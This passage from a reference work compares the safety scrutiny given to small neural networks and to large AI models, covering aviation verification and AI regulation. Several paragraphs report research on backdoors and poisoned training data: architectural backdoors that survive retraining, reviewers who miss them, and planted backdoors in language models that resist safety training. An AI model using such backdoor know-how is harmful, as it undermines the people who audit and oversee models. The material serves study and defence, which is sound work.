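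The result gives no reason to check a small language model's training data less carefully than a large one's. It is less informative about other kinds of model and attack. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Even the smallest model in the study had more than 40,000 times as many parameters as the largest ordinary classifier in the Texas Instruments catalogue. Makers of sensor networks can also record their own training data, which gives outsiders fewer chances to add to it.

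Those makers may still download someone else's network design. Childress and colleagues report that a security company scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. Some contained branches that looked like architectural backdoors. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger those branches, so they may be false alarms.

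Retraining a downloaded network on clean data does not reliably remove such a branch. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all of a network's weights and retrained it. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a backdoor stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time after the same treatment. In a user study by the same researchers, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added branch. A reviewer who is asked to check every connection has a better chance of doing so in a network with a few thousand parameters.

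### Small and large language models compared

In comparisons of safety behaviour, larger models are not consistently better or worse than smaller ones. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to try to get harmful answers from models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. This was harder with larger models when they had been trained with human feedback, but size made little difference for the other types tested.

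Larger models can also learn bad behaviour more easily. In 2024 Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data that included a small share of harmful examples, and the larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with safety training, which worked least well on the largest models.

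All these experiments used models much weaker than today's. They suggest that it may be easier to get a harmful answer from a phone model, while a larger model may be more likely to retain behaviour that its developers are trying to remove. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are difficult to monitor, which is another reason for concern about large models. But those models differ from earlier ones in training as well as size.

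### What EASA and Collins proved

A project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace shows how much a proof contributes to the approval of a small network. They published their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, in April 2023. According to EASA, the network estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last, and maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate.

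Cofer lists three properties that the team checked: stability, robustness and the monotonicity property described earlier. Stability means that small changes to a known example do not cause large changes in the output. Aviation engineers use "robustness" to mean how the network responds near the edge of the conditions it was designed for, which differs slightly from the word's meaning elsewhere in this reference.

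*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes the verification of a network with hundreds of inputs. Ideally, each property would hold for every possible series of sensor readings. To make the check easier with so many inputs, the team replaced each global property with a set of local ones, each covering a region around one example in the test data. They wrote these as linear constraints for a verifier, and combined bound calculations with simulations that searched for counterexamples.

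A proof around every test example still leaves the inputs between them unverified. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to collect evidence that the local properties are a good substitute for the global one, and to calculate how large the error could be. The properties also do not always hold, as verifiers showed in the 2025 competition, which included networks from this project.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet several of its objectives for certifying machine learning, but that the tools need to scale better and work on more kinds of network. It deliberately did not recommend a particular tool.

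### The other evidence an aircraft network needs

A network that always predicted 500 hours of remaining life would be useless, but it would pass all three checks. Its output would never change, so it would be stable, and more wear would never raise the estimate. The team therefore used statistical methods to check the quality of the data, and an applicant for approval would have to show much more.

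Cofer outlines a draft industry standard, AS6983, that divides the work into four stages:

1. Define the conditions in which the network will operate, and show that the training and test data represent them.
2. Show that the trained network behaves acceptably on new inputs, under small disturbances and at the edge of those conditions.
3. Write the software that will run the network, and check it with conventional methods.
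4. Show that this software keeps the trained network's properties on the aircraft's own hardware.

Proofs about the trained network belong mainly to stage 2. In stage 4, an engineer has to deal with rounding and compression, which can make the implementation behave differently from the network. Stage 1 depends on knowledge of the world. If every bearing in the data came from one factory, verification would not reveal that bearings from another factory wear out differently.

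Cofer points out that two standard software checks cannot reveal unintended behaviour in a neural network. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of a program, but a few inputs can exercise all of a network's code because the same operations run for every input. They also check that each part of the program serves a written requirement, but no individual weight in a network corresponds to one.

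EASA's follow-up research therefore went beyond proofs. EASA says the research examined whether data are representative, whether performance carries over to new cases, and whether models and training methods are robust.

### Rules based on computation and rules based on use

Regulators have two main ways to decide which models to examine. Some count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough sign of its capabilities. Others consider what the system does. The table uses thresholds from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute. Most of the dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, National Law Review and IAPP's *The new frontier*.

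| Rules | What they cover | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Basic duties from 10²³ training operations; full duties from 10²⁵, or if the EU's AI Office designates the model | Duties apply |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Certain uses, such as hiring and credit, and certain products | Duties start in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products |
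| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and a developer with annual revenue of at least $500 million | In effect since January 2026, with some parts starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026 |
| EASA's AI specifications | AI in aviation, with more evidence for greater risk | Still a proposal in September 2026 |

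A neural network that runs on a microcontroller is far below these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example, so a simple network with 1,000 parameters that processes 100 million examples needs about 6 × 10¹¹ operations. That is about 17 trillion times fewer than 10²⁵. By the same estimate, training a phone model with three billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models would apply to it, but it would be far below the thresholds for the full duties and the state laws.

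Computation is also an imperfect guide to danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered. CSIS gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million. Michigan legislators have proposed a lower cost threshold that appears to target such models. The EU's AI Office can avoid the problem by designating a smaller model directly.

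The state laws, which California, New York and Illinois had enacted by October (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), may not last in their present form. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a federal law to override state AI laws.

Use-based rules can apply to a network of any size, but they have exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also clarifies that an AI system has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. By this test, an arc-fault detector has a safety function, but a network that only makes a motor more efficient does not. The detector would still count as a high-risk product component only if the product came under one of the laws listed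 in the AI Act and needed an outside body's assessment.

The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also moved machinery to a separate approach for its own sector to avoid overlap between two sets of rules, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

Medical regulators already base scrutiny on risk. The FDA sorts devices into three classes and generally requires more evidence for riskier ones, whether or not they contain a neural network. According to National Law Review, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will now start later for medical devices and some other products, but EU medical-device law still applies to those devices in the meantime.

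Aviation rules are less settled. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference does not list the second proposal among the agency's recent work.

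### The case for equal scrutiny

The harm a network can do depends heavily on how people use it and how many copies they install. A simple estimate of the number of failures is

failures per year = copies × decisions per copy per year × chance of failure per decision.

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. Suppose ten million homes each have an arc-fault detector that makes one decision per second. Together the detectors make about 3 × 10¹⁴ decisions a year. If one in a trillion is wrong, they make about 300 wrong decisions a year.

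Testing cannot easily establish that a network fails less than once in a trillion decisions. To be 99.9% confident of that, a tester would need to run the network on about 6.9 trillion randomly drawn examples without a failure. A computer could run a tiny network that many times, but nobody has that many independent recordings of real circuits. A proof can cover a whole range of signals at once, but only for properties an engineer can write down.

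Identical copies also share their faults. If a popular new appliance produced electrical noise that hid the signs of an arc, detectors could fail in thousands of homes in the same month. An ordinary field trial held before the appliance went on sale would not reveal the problem.

Proofs are often practical for small networks with few inputs, as the ACAS Xu results show. Refusing to approve a small network may also have few drawbacks. Cofer observes that engineers use networks in the simplest aviation systems to save memory or computing time, although conventional alternatives exist. A manufacturer that cannot justify the network can go back to the conventional method.

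### The case against

The strongest reason to examine large models more closely is that people cannot list in advance everything the models might do. An arc-fault detector with two possible answers can cut the power unnecessarily or fail to cut it when needed. Either error could be serious, but an engineer can plan for both, for instance by adding an ordinary fuse.

A frontier model can write programs, persuade people and operate other software. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The White House then briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release, but settled on a voluntary scheme. Testing for unexpected abilities like these makes sense for Mythos but would be a waste of money for a motor-fault detector.

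Equal scrutiny could also put small manufacturers at a disadvantage, because much of the cost is the same however many devices they sell. If checking a network costs $50,000, it adds $50 per device in a run of 1,000 and half a cent per device in a run of ten million. The EU regulation addresses a similar problem by extending several of the AI Act's concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

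Verification takes more than computing time. Five of the seven verifiers that Kaulen and colleagues list in the 2025 competition depended at least partly on commercial or closed-source software. The manufacturer would also need someone to write suitable properties and interpret the results. A chip supplier could help by publishing tested properties and scripts for common uses. But it could not verify each standard network once for all customers, because they retrain the networks on their own data and a proof does not carry over to new weights.

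These objections are convincing against applying every test to every model. They are weaker against requiring good evidence from the maker of a safety device, because a small company's product can cause as much harm as a large company's. Regulators could make that evidence less expensive to produce without accepting a higher risk.

### Equal standards with different evidence

Two networks in the same job can get equal scrutiny without the same tests, because they can meet the same limit on acceptable risk with different evidence. EASA recommends something similar for aviation in its 2026 paper, which states that the effort put into assurance should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. If staff fully and independently check everything a tool produces, the tool may not need separate approval.

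Under Cofer's proposals, engineers could treat a network as a black box if its failure would have only minor effects. They would test whether it meets its requirements and document its operating conditions, data and basic design.

A network whose failure could be catastrophic would need much stronger evidence. Cofer would allow such a network only if it is small or has a few well-defined numerical inputs with known limits. The applicant would have to follow the full process for managing data and training, and justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. Ways to justify that claim include formal verification, conventional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing.

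Complex networks, including most that interpret images, cannot yet meet those requirements, so the same standard may exclude a large network from a job that a small one is allowed to do. In that setting, small networks receive more formal analysis because it is possible to analyse them that way.

A system can sometimes include a network that nobody can verify, if something simpler supervises it. In a flight demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network planned how to avoid another aircraft while a backup planner prepared an alternative. A separate monitor predicted where both plans would lead and could switch to the backup. The team also tested this setup with a deliberately defective network. The safety argument depends mainly on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can check by other means.

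US researchers are working on a similarly flexible approach. In a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. They organise the evidence for it around three "overarching properties": the developers have defined the right behaviour, the system carries it out, and anything else it does is acceptably safe. Proofs, tests and monitors can all help show that a system has these properties.

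For an arc-fault detector, this approach would mean proving properties over realistic ranges of current where possible, showing that the recordings represent real homes, and testing the finished device. A network that only makes small adjustments to a fan's energy use could need little more than ordinary product testing, as long as a separate control prevents overheating.

Language models that run on phones fit this scheme least well. They are too large for useful proofs about their general behaviour but too small for the laws aimed at frontier models, and people can use them for almost anything. A company that builds one into a medical or safety product would have to supply evidence for that particular use. For other uses, the main safeguards are the developer's own tests and filters.
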